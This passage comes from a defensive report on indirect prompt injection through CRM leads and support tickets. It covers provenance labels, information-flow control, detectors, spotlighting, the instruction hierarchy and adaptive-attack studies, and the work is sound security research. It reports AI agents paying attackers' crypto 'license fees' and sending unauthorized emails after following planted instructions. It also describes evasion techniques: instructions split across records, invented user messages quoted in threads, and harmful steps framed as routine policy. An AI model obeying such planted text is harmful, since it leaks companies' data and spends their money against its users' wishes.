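Some attackers already seem to be trying to make money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites and took this as evidence of shared tools, though neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context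 poisoning* reports that another security company, Zscaler, found a site disguised as a download page for programmers, with instructions for visiting agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's own test, four of 26 models paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the requested amount, so it isn't clear that the trick has worked on a real victim.

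### What criminals discuss, and what they already use

Criminals have noticed indirect injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the email-security company Proofpoint found tools for it on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) lists calendar invitations and web pages among the delivery routes. The prices suggest that sellers expect to find buyers, but they don't show that the tools work, since the sellers may be dishonest.

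The security-ratings company Bitsight counted posts on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. The figure combines all three topics, and much of the rise may come from criminals who want to use agents themselves. For example, one seller offers an agent that runs on stolen AI accounts and looks for weaknesses in other people's systems. Jailbreaking is still the biggest AI topic on these forums.

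Attackers can also steal CRM data without manipulating a model. In June 2026, an attacker got into the systems that connect Klue, a market-intelligence company, to its customers' software. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the attacker used OAuth, a standard that lets one service access another without a password, to reach Salesforce data belonging to several companies. The victims included the security companies Huntress and Tanium. One break-in of this kind can expose many companies' records, whereas a planted lead works only if an agent reads it, follows its instructions and has a way to send the data out.

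### The records nobody outside can search

Researchers often disclose vulnerabilities that use this route, but there is no public evidence that attackers often use it. As of mid-October 2026, no company appears to have confirmed that a criminal stole its data through a planted lead, case or ticket. Salesforce said it had found no exploitation of SalesBleed.

Part of the reason may be that hardly anyone can look for injections in these records, since web crawlers can't read a company's leads or support cases. Google's archive leaves out sites that require a login, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that theirs may underrepresent such material. They point out that customer-support agents often work behind logins. A low count of injections on the public web is therefore weak evidence about CRM systems, where an attacker has more to gain from each success.

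An attack of this kind would also be hard to recognise afterwards. The logs would record the actions under the name of a salesperson who remembers asking only about a new lead. The best evidence would be the planted lead, which a company can search for in its own records. Salesforce could perhaps search for planted leads across all its customers, but it would have to read their confidential records. The reassurance offered by its statement about SalesBleed depends on what it was able to search.

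The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that attackers are not regularly using contact forms to steal customer data in bulk from CRM systems. Criminals who steal data on that scale often try to sell it or extort money from the victim, and either can expose the theft, so at least one case would probably have surfaced by now. In the Klue breach, for example, outside security companies were publishing reports before Klue described it publicly. But a competitor who wanted a single manufacturer's deal sizes would have good reason to keep quiet, and a theft like that could easily go unnoticed.

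Salesforce and Microsoft could do the most to establish whether attackers use this route. With their customers' consent, they could count the form submissions that contain instructions for AI systems and publish the totals, which would let companies compare the risk with that on the public web. Even a count that missed subtler attacks would be more useful than another demonstration that the attack is possible.

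## Recording which fields came from outside

A company has to know which text in its records came from outsiders before it can count the planted instructions or stop an agent from acting on them. It needs the text's *provenance*, a record of who or what supplied it and how it arrived. Most platforms store some provenance, but they do so to measure marketing or route requests, so it is often missing where an agent would need it.

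### What platforms already store

Salesforce's guide to managing leads (2023) defines the Lead Source field as the marketing channel that produced the lead, with default values such as web, advertisement and trade show. The field therefore doesn't show who typed the text. A salesperson may enter a trade-show lead by hand, but a stranger on the website may also say they heard about the company at a trade show. If the company fills Lead Source from that answer, the stranger chooses the value.

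The creator listed on a lead can be misleading. Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce administrators, explains that Web-to-Lead has a Default Lead Creator setting, where the administrator picks the employee who will appear to have created every lead from the form. A check that trusted any lead listed as created by staff would therefore trust every public submission through the form.

Emails have a better marker. An older edition of Salesforce's developer reference describes a field called Incoming, which is true for emails the company received and false for emails it sent. Programs can search by this field and set it when they store an email. They apparently can't change it afterwards, although they can change the email's HTML body. The field is also of little help when a reply quotes the customer's message, because the whole email is marked as sent even though half its text may be the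 customer's.

Zendesk, which sells software for handling support tickets, attaches its markers to each comment. According to Zendesk's *Ticket comments*, a comment comes with its author's ID, the channel it arrived through and, if something looks odd, one or more warning flags. For example, Zendesk adds a flag when the author was not signed in or when an email's sender and reply-to addresses don't match. Some flags come with the value "trusted: false", which looks like the kind of marker an agent needs.

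But these flags mostly concern whether the author is who they claim to be. A customer who signs in under their own name and plants an instruction may get no flag at all, and Zendesk omits the flags field when a comment has none. The author's ID is more useful, since software can look up whether it belongs to a customer or an employee. A program with access to Zendesk can set that ID to somebody else's, though, so its reliability depends on the programs that create comments.

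| Marker | What it covers | Can the submitter set it? | Does an agent's query return it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Lead Source | The whole lead | Yes, if the company fills it from the form | Only if the query asks for it |
| Salesforce lead creator | The whole lead | No, the administrator picks an employee | Only if the query asks for it |
| Salesforce case origin | The whole case | Only by choosing a channel | Only if the query asks for it |
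| Salesforce Incoming flag | One email | No, the software that stores the email sets it | Only if the query asks for it |
| Zendesk author | One comment | Not through an ordinary form, but a program can | Yes, unless the connecting software drops it |
| Zendesk channel and flags | One comment | Only indirectly, by how they send it | Yes, unless the connecting software drops it |

ServiceNow and Jira Service Management tickets also name a caller or reporter, but the person who opened a ticket may have written only some of it.

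The last column matters because software that receives only a query's results can't use a marker that stays in the database. In Zenity Labs' Prompt Mines attack, for example, Einstein's query returned only the subject of each case, so the results would not have shown where a planted case came from.

None of these markers is attached to an individual field of a lead or a case. This is a serious gap because a lead usually contains both a stranger's comments and a salesperson's notes. No major CRM is known to give agents an integrity label for each field, a tag that records how far the value's source is trusted and that software can check before the agent acts. A vendor may offer something similar under another name.

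### How text loses its source

Even a good marker on the original record helps only while the text stays there. When a salesperson converts a lead that seems worth pursuing, Salesforce copies the lead's standard fields into an account, a contact and an opportunity (the record of a possible sale). The outsider's text may then be in records that appear to come only from employees.

An administrator could keep a marker through this step. Salesforce lets companies add their own fields to leads and choose where each one goes on conversion, so the manufacturer could add a checkbox for "contains outside text" and map it to a matching checkbox on all three new records. But each checkbox would still cover a whole record, so one outside sentence would make an entire account suspect, even if an employee had maintained it for ten years.

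Merging duplicates causes a similar problem. If an employee merges a web lead with one that a colleague typed in, the surviving record may keep the comments from the web lead and the source from the colleague's entry.

Automated copying often replaces the author with the account that did the copying. In a question on Zendesk's forum, *Why does the new ticket created via the API already have an audit array?*, Андрей12 (2022) complained that when his software created tickets for clients, the history showed an employee as the author. According to Zendesk's *Ticket Audit events reference*, the history does give a change its own channel marker if it came by a different route from the rest of the update. A developer could perhaps use this history to work out where a piece of text came from, but not if the integration had already put an employee's name on it.

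Staff cause the same loss when they copy outside text by hand. A support worker who receives a complaint by phone or private email may copy it into a new ticket. In Zendesk, the person who submits a ticket is normally the author of its first comment, so the customer's words may appear under the worker's name.

Sometimes the platform records who wrote each message but provides that information through only one of its interfaces. In *Ticket comments are incomplete and inaccurate*, another post on a Zendesk forum, a developer wrote that one interface gave him Instagram conversations as separate messages, each with its author's role. The interface for ticket comments gave him the customer's and employee's messages jumbled together in a single comment, with −1 as the author. An agent connected to the second interface could not have separated them. This is one user's complaint, and Zendesk may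 have fixed the problem since.

Companies also export records to a data warehouse, where analysts and agents can query data from many systems at once. CData's *EmailMessage*, a page from a company that sells database connectors, lists the columns for emails in Salesforce's Data Cloud. One column identifies the system that an email's record came from, but it doesn't show whether an outsider wrote the email, because a stranger's enquiry and the chief executive's reply can both come from the CRM.

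AI-written summaries are probably the worst case. An agent reads a stranger's 2,000-word description and saves three sentences in a summary field. The CRM correctly records the company's own software as the author. If the description contained an instruction, the summary may repeat it in cleaner English, now credited to a more trusted author, and the next agent to open the lead may read only the summary.

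### The propagation rule

Information-flow control is an older branch of computer security that deals with this problem. Software labels each piece of data, works out the labels of anything derived from it and checks those labels before an action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about prototypes for agents, describes confidentiality labels, which record who may read the data, and integrity labels, which record how far its source is trusted. Integrity labels are the kind that matters for planted text.

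The rule for integrity is that a derived value takes the lowest integrity among its inputs:

integrity(output) = min(integrity(input 1), …, integrity(input n))

With only two levels, "inside" and "outside", a single outside input makes the output outside. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a security system for agents that keep data between requests, applies this rule to an email summary. A summary of a low-integrity email also has low integrity, however capable the model that wrote it. Without this rule, an attacker could "launder" text by having a model rephrase it.

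Suppose a lead at the manufacturer has five fields.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted name | The stranger | Outside |
| Submitted description | The stranger | Outside |
| Employee's rating | The salesperson, who picks a number from 1 to 5 | Inside |
| AI summary | A model that reads the description | Outside |
| Score | A formula that combines the rating and the summary | Outside |

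The stranger typed only the first two fields, but the last two are also marked as outside text. The summary depends entirely on the description. The score depends partly on an employee's judgement, but a field with both inside and outside sources gets the lower of the two trust levels, which is outside.

Letting an agent read a score of 92 is fairly safe, because a number can't contain an instruction to email the customer list. But the stranger could have raised that score by claiming to need 10,000 units, without planting any instruction. If the company automatically offers a discount to every lead above 80, the stranger would get one on the strength of an unsupported claim. The label's warning against using the score for that decision is therefore justified.

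Whether the rating counts as inside or outside is debatable. The salesperson presumably read the description before choosing a number, so a strict reading of the rule would make the rating outside too. Treating it as inside assumes that a value no longer counts as outside once it depends on a person's judgement. This is reasonable when the salesperson is choosing one of five numbers, but much less so if they copy a sentence from the description into a notes field.

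Labels also have to follow decisions. Suppose a workflow sends every lead with a score above 80 to the enterprise sales team, and the score depends on text a stranger wrote. The workflow copies none of that text, but the stranger has still influenced who gets the lead. *SPA* therefore keeps a label for the circumstances in which each step runs. A step that depends on an "if" condition takes on the label of the data in that condition, so the assignment to the enterprise team would count as outside.

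A formula has a known list of inputs, but a model may use anything in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) therefore gives each response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. If the salesperson's assistant reads a web lead and then drafts a note about a long-standing customer in the same conversation, the note is also labeled as outside, even if it never refers to the lead.

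### When most of the CRM counts as outside

The rule is safe, but it can count too much data as outside. A web lead becomes a contact and an account. An agent summarises the account, another uses the summary to estimate next quarter's sales, and a manager asks a third agent about the estimate. After a year, most of the manufacturer's CRM could count as outside, including the sales forecast.

When a model combines several sources, software can currently only assume that the output carries all their labels. Labels can spread this way until nearly every value has the same one, and the label no longer separates dangerous data from safe data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and treats label tracking through language models as an open problem. A company that blocked agents from acting on outside text would then have to block most of the agents' work or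 approve it by hand.

One remedy in the paper replaces firm labels with fuzzy ones that estimate how much information from each source has reached the output. This might work better for protecting confidentiality than for preventing injection. Leaking one word from a long contract is usually minor, but one planted sentence in a long conversation can determine which tool the agent calls.

Another approach is to find out which messages influenced a response and generate it again with only those in the context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* credits this method to Siddiqui and colleagues and describes the new response as about as useful as the original. In the earlier example, software could regenerate the note about the long-standing customer without the web lead in the context, and the new note could be labelled as inside. This requires extra analysis and a second model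 call.

Simpler measures could also prevent much of the spread. The manufacturer could calculate one score from the rating and another from the summary, instead of mixing them. The first would still count as internal, so a workflow could use it to offer discounts. Separate boxes for the customer's words and the employee's notes would also help, because labeling each field does little good if people mix sources within a field.

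### Who may raise a label

Some outside data has to become trusted eventually, or the company could never use a new customer's address. In information-flow control, raising data's integrity label is called *endorsement*. Neither the submitter nor an agent that has read the submission should be able to endorse the data, because the submission could contain planted instructions to raise the label. Microsoft's prototype has a similar restriction for confidentiality. One of its example policies lets an agent share data with new readers on its own only if nothing untrusted has entered its context.

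An employee's review is the natural way to raise a field's label, and it works well for short, checkable values. A salesperson who calls the phone number on a lead and speaks to the buyer has good grounds for marking the number as verified. The comments box should keep its old label, because the call verified only the number.

Free text is harder to handle because a reviewer who approves a description has usually decided only that the enquiry is real, not that an agent may safely follow whatever it says. For example, a request to "send the full price list to everyone on this thread" could come from a real buyer and still be unsafe for an agent to follow. Reviewers can also miss instructions in a long message, or in characters that the screen doesn't display.

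It is safer for the employee to write something new than to approve the outsider's text. If the salesperson reads the description and picks "bulk order" from a menu, that choice can be marked as inside while the description stays marked as outside. If they do approve the original text, the approval should apply only to that exact wording and lapse when anyone edits it. It should also record the reviewer's name, so that an investigator can tell a careful check from one of 300 approvals made in an afternoon. Microsoft warns that constantly approving agents' actions makes people less vigilant, and there is no reason to think that approving labels would be different.

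### Passing labels to an agent from another company

A CRM vendor could build labels for its own agent without coordinating with other companies. But customers also connect CRM data to agents from other developers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and those agents need the labels in a format they can process.

MCP already lets a server, the software that offers tools to an agent, attach a few hints to each tool. A post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes hints for whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data and whether a repeated call is safe. The closest to an integrity label is openWorldHint, which indicates that a tool deals with outside entities. It works well for a web search but poorly for a CRM query, because the company's database looks like a closed system even when strangers wrote half the text in it. The hint also applies to the whole tool,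 so it can't distinguish the salesperson's rating from the visitor's comments.

Of several proposals that would go further, the most relevant is SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. Morrow's November 2025 summary, in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, describes labels on tool results, rules for carrying those labels through a session, and separate labels for each item in a mixed result. If a search returned one web lead and one account written by staff, the two could then have different labels. That comes close to what a CRM needs, though each label would normally cover a whole record rather than a single field.

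The proposal has moved slowly. The Model Context Protocol group that studies tool annotations listed it as a draft in April 2026. In late November, it was not listed among the protocol's accepted or final proposals, and the group still listed whether tool responses should carry annotations at all as an open question. The group can only make recommendations.

The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, according to a roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated in November. The roadmap's priorities don't include trust labels, and older proposals now need a sponsor before their next formal review. A proposal also has to be final about two and a half months before the release, so SEP-1913 would have to move unusually fast to be included. The maintainers are also considering dropping some existing labels, for a text's intended audience and priority, because most developers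 haven't adopted them, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone proposing new ones.

Microsoft's prototype sends labels without waiting for a new standard, by listing them in a field that MCP messages already have for extra information. Each label can apply to a particular part of a message, so a lead's description can be marked as untrusted and its rating as trusted. GitHub's MCP server can already return labels in this format, but only one for each whole result. It labels files from public code repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. A CRM vendor shouldn't copy the rule for private files, because a company's own automation often moves strangers' text into places where only staff can write.

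However, an agent's software will ignore extra information it doesn't recognise. Microsoft has added experimental support to GitHub's command-line coding agent and to its own framework for building agents, and plans to work with the MCP community on a shared proposal. It also offers a gateway that adds labels to the output of existing servers, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and would still need to know which CRM fields strangers can fill. WebMCP, a separate protocol through which web pages offer tools to agents, has a simpler marker. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* describes it as a hint that a tool's output may contain content from users or third parties.

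All these schemes depend on an honest server. Microsoft's incident-response team describes an attack in which a developer changes an approved server's tool description and the change takes effect without a new review. The same developer could presumably mark hostile text as trusted. MCP therefore requires agents' software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Its maintainers also argue that a label that is useful only when true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it.

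That objection is weaker for a company that connects an agent to its own CRM, because it already relies on that server for the records themselves. A missing or wrong label is the more likely failure there. MCP's existing hints sensibly default to the worst case when a tool doesn't set them. If software likewise assumed that outsiders could write to any unlabelled CRM field, a forgotten label would only be inconvenient for the company, though a field wrongly marked as internal could still let a stranger's instruction through.

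## Screening submissions and marking them as data in the prompt

Once a company knows which text came from outside, it can screen the text and hold back anything suspicious, or let the text through marked as data that the model should not treat as instructions. Both defences leave outside text in the context of an agent that has tools. They work only if a detector or a model judges the text correctly, and an attacker can keep rewording it until one of them makes a mistake.

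### Checks at submission

The simplest checks verify the sender. A support portal can require a login, and a mail server can check that a message really came from the domain in its sender address. These checks deter bulk abuse and give an investigator somewhere to start. But they only establish who is writing, and an attacker can open an ordinary customer account. A contact form for new customers also can't require a login.

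Removing invisible characters also takes little effort. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that don't appear on the screen. An attacker can use them to write text that the model receives but the salesperson never sees. Software can safely delete most of them, but Persian spelling and many emoji depend on a few. The salesperson and the agent then read the same text, but visible instructions still get through. Length caps help even less, since an attacker can submit several records.

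A classifier goes further and checks the text itself for injections. After ForcedLeak, Noma advised companies to validate every user-controlled field and run injection detection on it, according to Martin. Salesforce's statement about its fix mentioned only the block on untrusted web addresses.

Submission is a convenient time for this check because nobody is waiting for an answer yet, so the company can hold a suspicious lead overnight without much harm. But the classifier checks each submission on its own, without information about which tools the agent will have or which other records will appear beside it. Zenity split its Prompt Mines instructions over four cases, and a classifier that read each subject line separately would have had much less evidence of an attack. A submission check also misses leads that staff import from a spreadsheet and records that were in the database before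 the company installed the check.

### Checks when the agent reads

A classifier can instead check query results just before they enter the context. It then processes the four subject lines together, in the order the model will read them, and this month's version can check a lead from three years ago. But it has to run every time an agent reads a record, and a false alarm interrupts an employee who is waiting for an answer.

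In a post documenting this placement, Microsoft writes that its Prompt Shields service can inspect MCP tools' descriptions and output before they enter an agent's context, and that another product raises alerts about suspicious tool output. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rates. An alert is also useful only if it stops something. In Capsule's ShareLeak test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request, but the data still got out. ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout Costello's test and did not prevent the theft. No measured detection rate for Salesforce's or ServiceNow's own filters appears to be public.

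Microsoft also suggests using Prompt Shields to find commands in tool descriptions, where they don't belong. This test is sensible for documentation but less useful for a support queue, where nearly every honest message tells the company to do something.

### What a detector costs and what it misses

Suppose a company receives 10,000 tickets a day, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The detector will hold up about 100 honest tickets a day, and an employee who needs three minutes to check each one will spend five hours on them. If 20 of the day's tickets are attacks and the detector catches 95% of them, the employee will see about 19 real attacks among roughly 119 alarms. Most days probably have no attacks, and on those days every alarm is false.

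The detector may also miss some of the 20 attacks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

An attack that gets past the detector still has to work on the model. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and the model follows the injected instructions in 5% of those, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to about 5%. This is the best argument for having a detector, but it assumes that the detector and the model fail independently. Text that reads like ordinary company policy may well get past both.

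Two published results suggest how far real attempts depart from independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where independence would have made success practically certain. The formula is therefore about right for a handful of attempts but overestimates attackers' success over hundreds. Many attackers with different ideas may do better than one. In the public competition that He and Zharmagambetov helped write up, successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

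These figures measure how often models obey injected instructions rather than how often detectors miss them, so they are only a guide to the 64%. A company can reduce the harm from false alarms more easily than it can reduce their number. It can send a flagged ticket to an employee instead of the AI agent, and the employee can answer the customer as usual.

### Detecting an injection from the model's internal states

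Most detectors read the same text as the agent. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues instead used the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes its context. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns those numbers into one score, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

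They tested eight open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the hardest test, where the tasks, attacks and agent instructions were all absent from training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen step with an injection higher than a randomly chosen step without one, so guessing would give 0.5.

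The models often obeyed an injection even when the probe could detect it from their hidden states. Dong and colleagues' software therefore starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions when the probe's score passes a threshold, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. On difficult attacks, this cut the success rate from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 44.0% to 7.0% for GPT-oss-20B. Completion of ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 92.4% to 89.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 70.6% to 66.8% for GPT-oss-20B.

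A company that rents a closed model can't read the model's hidden states. The company could perhaps run a small open model alongside it as a detector, because a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did.

The results against adaptive attacks are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers rewrote injections until the agent followed them, and the probes still detected them almost perfectly. But the researchers didn't try to find versions that would also evade the probes. In a second test, they added a line telling the model not to represent its awareness of the injection, which seems unlikely to defeat a probe.

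It is also unclear how the probe would handle support tickets. Dong and colleagues looked for the plain-language description that best matched each probe's scores, and for Qwen3-8B it was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. "Please reply in Spanish" is such a directive, and honest customers write many others. A high AUROC on AgentDojo doesn't show how many of 10,000 real tickets the probe would flag.

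### Marking outside text

Marking leaves the text in place and is meant to help the model identify where it begins and ends. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), describes three ways to do this. A developer can put delimiters around the text, insert a marker character between all the words (*datamarking*), or encode the whole text in a format such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case, the developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

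The table shows how the description on an honest lead would reach the model under each method, including two that the next part explains.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `Please send prices for 500 hinges` |
| Delimiters | `<<Please send prices for 500 hinges>>` |
| Datamarking | `Please^send^prices^for^500^hinges` |
| Encoding | `UGxlYXNlIHNlbmQgcHJpY2VzIGZvciA1MDAgaGluZ2Vz` |
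| Separate message role | The original text, in a message labelled as a tool result |
| Training to rank sources | The same message, but a model with different training |

Hines and colleagues tested the three kinds of marking on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from around 60%. In summarising tasks, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, though GPT-4 could handle the encoded text. The researchers advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns them can insert the same ones.

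These results are dated, because the models are from 2023 and the attacks were about as simple as an injection can be. Later work at Google also casts some doubt on why marking helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts markers into an email's sender, subject and body every eight characters. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to treat them as commands. If so, the model had not become much better at keeping a stranger's words separate from its user's. The researchers also expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

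Microsoft marks untrusted text with spotlighting, which it combines with Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Supabase uses a method close to delimiting. After General Analysis's demonstration with a planted support message, it began to wrap query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. The wrapper goes around the whole result, so Supabase doesn't need to know which columns customers can fill. This suits developers, who seldom want an agent to follow instructions in a database row.

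### Message roles and training

Most model providers let software send text in separate messages, each with a role. OpenAI's roles are *system* (rules from the model's provider), *developer* (rules from whoever built the application), *user* and *tool*. A lead that the agent looks up arrives in a tool message. The role is only another mark in the prompt until the model is trained to rank the roles. OpenAI calls this ranking the *instruction hierarchy*.

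Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of OpenAI's rule. Start with every response the model could give, and go through the roles from system down to tool. Each role's instructions permit a set of responses C. At each step,

allowed(new) = allowed(old) ∩ C, if any response is left; otherwise allowed(new) = allowed(old).

Under this formula, the model follows a lower role's instruction unless it conflicts with a higher role's. Suppose a salesperson asks for a summary of new leads in the CRM, and a planted comment contains an instruction to email the customer list as well. The agent could do both, so the instructions don't conflict, and the formula taken literally would allow the email. To block it, a developer has to add a rule that does conflict, such as a ban on sending email because of an instruction in a record. Models probably learn something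 stricter than the formula, since OpenAI also classes tool messages as untrusted, and Guo and colleagues show their trained model ignoring an instruction injected into one.

Two academic methods train models to tell instructions from data. StruQ gives the model separate sections for instructions and data, and trains it on examples where the right answer ignores a command in the data section. SecAlign shows the model a good and a bad response to the same injected text and trains it to prefer the good one. Meta has released models trained this way.

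Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote attacks. The second model tested its attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them, so they got harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. Ordinary code graded the answers. When people attacked the trained model and adapted as they went, it followed the higher-priority instruction 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on everyday requests fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

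That still leaves a failure rate of nearly one in eight under human attack, and tests of the hierarchy can be poor predictors of how an agent with a CRM will behave. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test, IHEval, gives the model completed tool calls and their results. A real agent chooses its own calls, and each one changes what it sees next.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences, including many of those above. They object that developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. They instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes a text, scores how well it worked, and uses the score to write the next one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

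Spotlighting and a similar defence had held the success rate of a fixed list of attacks to as little as 1%, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against Meta's SecAlign model rose from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

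Many of the winning texts presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Marking such text as data does little, because the model may correctly identify it as a stranger's and still treat the step as necessary. Other winning texts read like routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many honest messages.

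These numbers may not hold for a contact form. The program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. A stranger who fills in a form gets no score and often no reply, but could download one of the open detectors and practise on it. The study tested spotlighting with delimiters, the form that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the 95% doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would work.

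Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop careless attackers. They also note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks as part of training. The later OpenAI work on GPT-5-Mini, which Nasr co-authored, does this.

Defences look better in measurements published since October 2025, though most of these tests are easier. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) refined attacks on agents step by step and then switched on AgentDojo's optional defences. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 47.8% of the attacks succeeded without a defence, 18.8% with delimiters and 4.1% with a detector. They seem to have refined the attacks with the defences off, so the last two figures probably overstate how well the defences work.

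Anthropic tested web-browsing agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time when Anthropic's improved safeguards were added. By July 2026, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

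That is real progress, and a company choosing a model for its CRM should take it into account. But the browser figures come from the model's own developer, and neither test covers sales leads or support tickets. A 2% success rate within 15 attempts is still a risk when an attacker can file thousands of cases.

### Whether injection can ever be fully prevented

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) try to explain why. They think it is wrong to describe the problem as instructions hidden in data, as people usually do. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. The request is normal, but its legitimacy depends on whether the head really approved it, which can't be determined from the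 text.

The argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. An honest person has written a true claim in one, and an attacker has written the same claim falsely in the other. The agent cannot check the claim, so it must act with the same probability *p* in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the honest request fails with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can only reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other.

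The reasoning is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show such a pair of situations will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. Suppose a customer and a thief who found the order number send the manufacturer identical messages asking it to ship the order to a new address. No one could tell from the messages which sender is the customer. If the company sends a code to the phone number on file, the situations no longer look identical and the proof no longer applies. However, an honest customer who has lost their phone can't complete this check.

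In one of their experiments, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed by a single clause. In one email the clause claimed some authority for the agent to act, and in the other it made a neutral request. Two of Meta's detectors could hardly tell them apart, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. The test was slightly unfair, because both emails in a pair looked like normal business and the detectors had no access to what the user had authorised. But it shows that a detector at the contact form can't judge a claim of approval.

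The researchers also gave an agent only the task of summarising email and counted how often it sent a reply anyway. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. The SecAlign version, which Meta had trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. The researchers suspect that training against crude commands had not made the model better at judging what its user had permitted. The ordinary model also replied to about half of the neutral emails, so part of the problem was a general tendency to send email.

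An attacker model that rewrote its emails up to 15 times in each of three runs got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It usually invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread. The rewritten emails, without further changes, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

This result supports the impossibility argument less than it seems to. The software around the agent can distinguish what the user typed from the invented message, which arrived in a stranger's email, but the model didn't use that information. If the software labeled text by source, it could refuse to count the quotation as the user's permission. The only claims it still couldn't check are those that no record can confirm, such as a customer's statement that a parcel arrived broken.

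In one experiment with no attacker, an employee forwarded an outsider's email with two requests, one that the agent could carry out and one that needed approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider without approval in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the instructions stated plainly that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% and 0%. A developer can write that instruction in a minute, and it is worth including even though an attacker may find a way around it.

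### Requests that a support agent should follow

Most marking relies on a rule that the model should ignore instructions in data. This works for an agent that only summarises, but a support agent has to act on customers' requests. If it is told to ignore only malicious instructions, it must still guess what the sender intends.

A better rule is for the agent to treat the ticket as evidence of what its writer wants, then decide whether that person may have it. A model can do the first step well even when the customer writes badly. The second step often needs no judgement, because ordinary code can check whether the order belongs to the account that filed the ticket and whether the refund is within the limit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose a similar division, in which a software layer checks claims against records while the model reasons about the context. A request for another customer's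 phone number would then fail however the attacker worded it, and the honest customer would get the refund.

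## Keeping outside text away from an agent's tools

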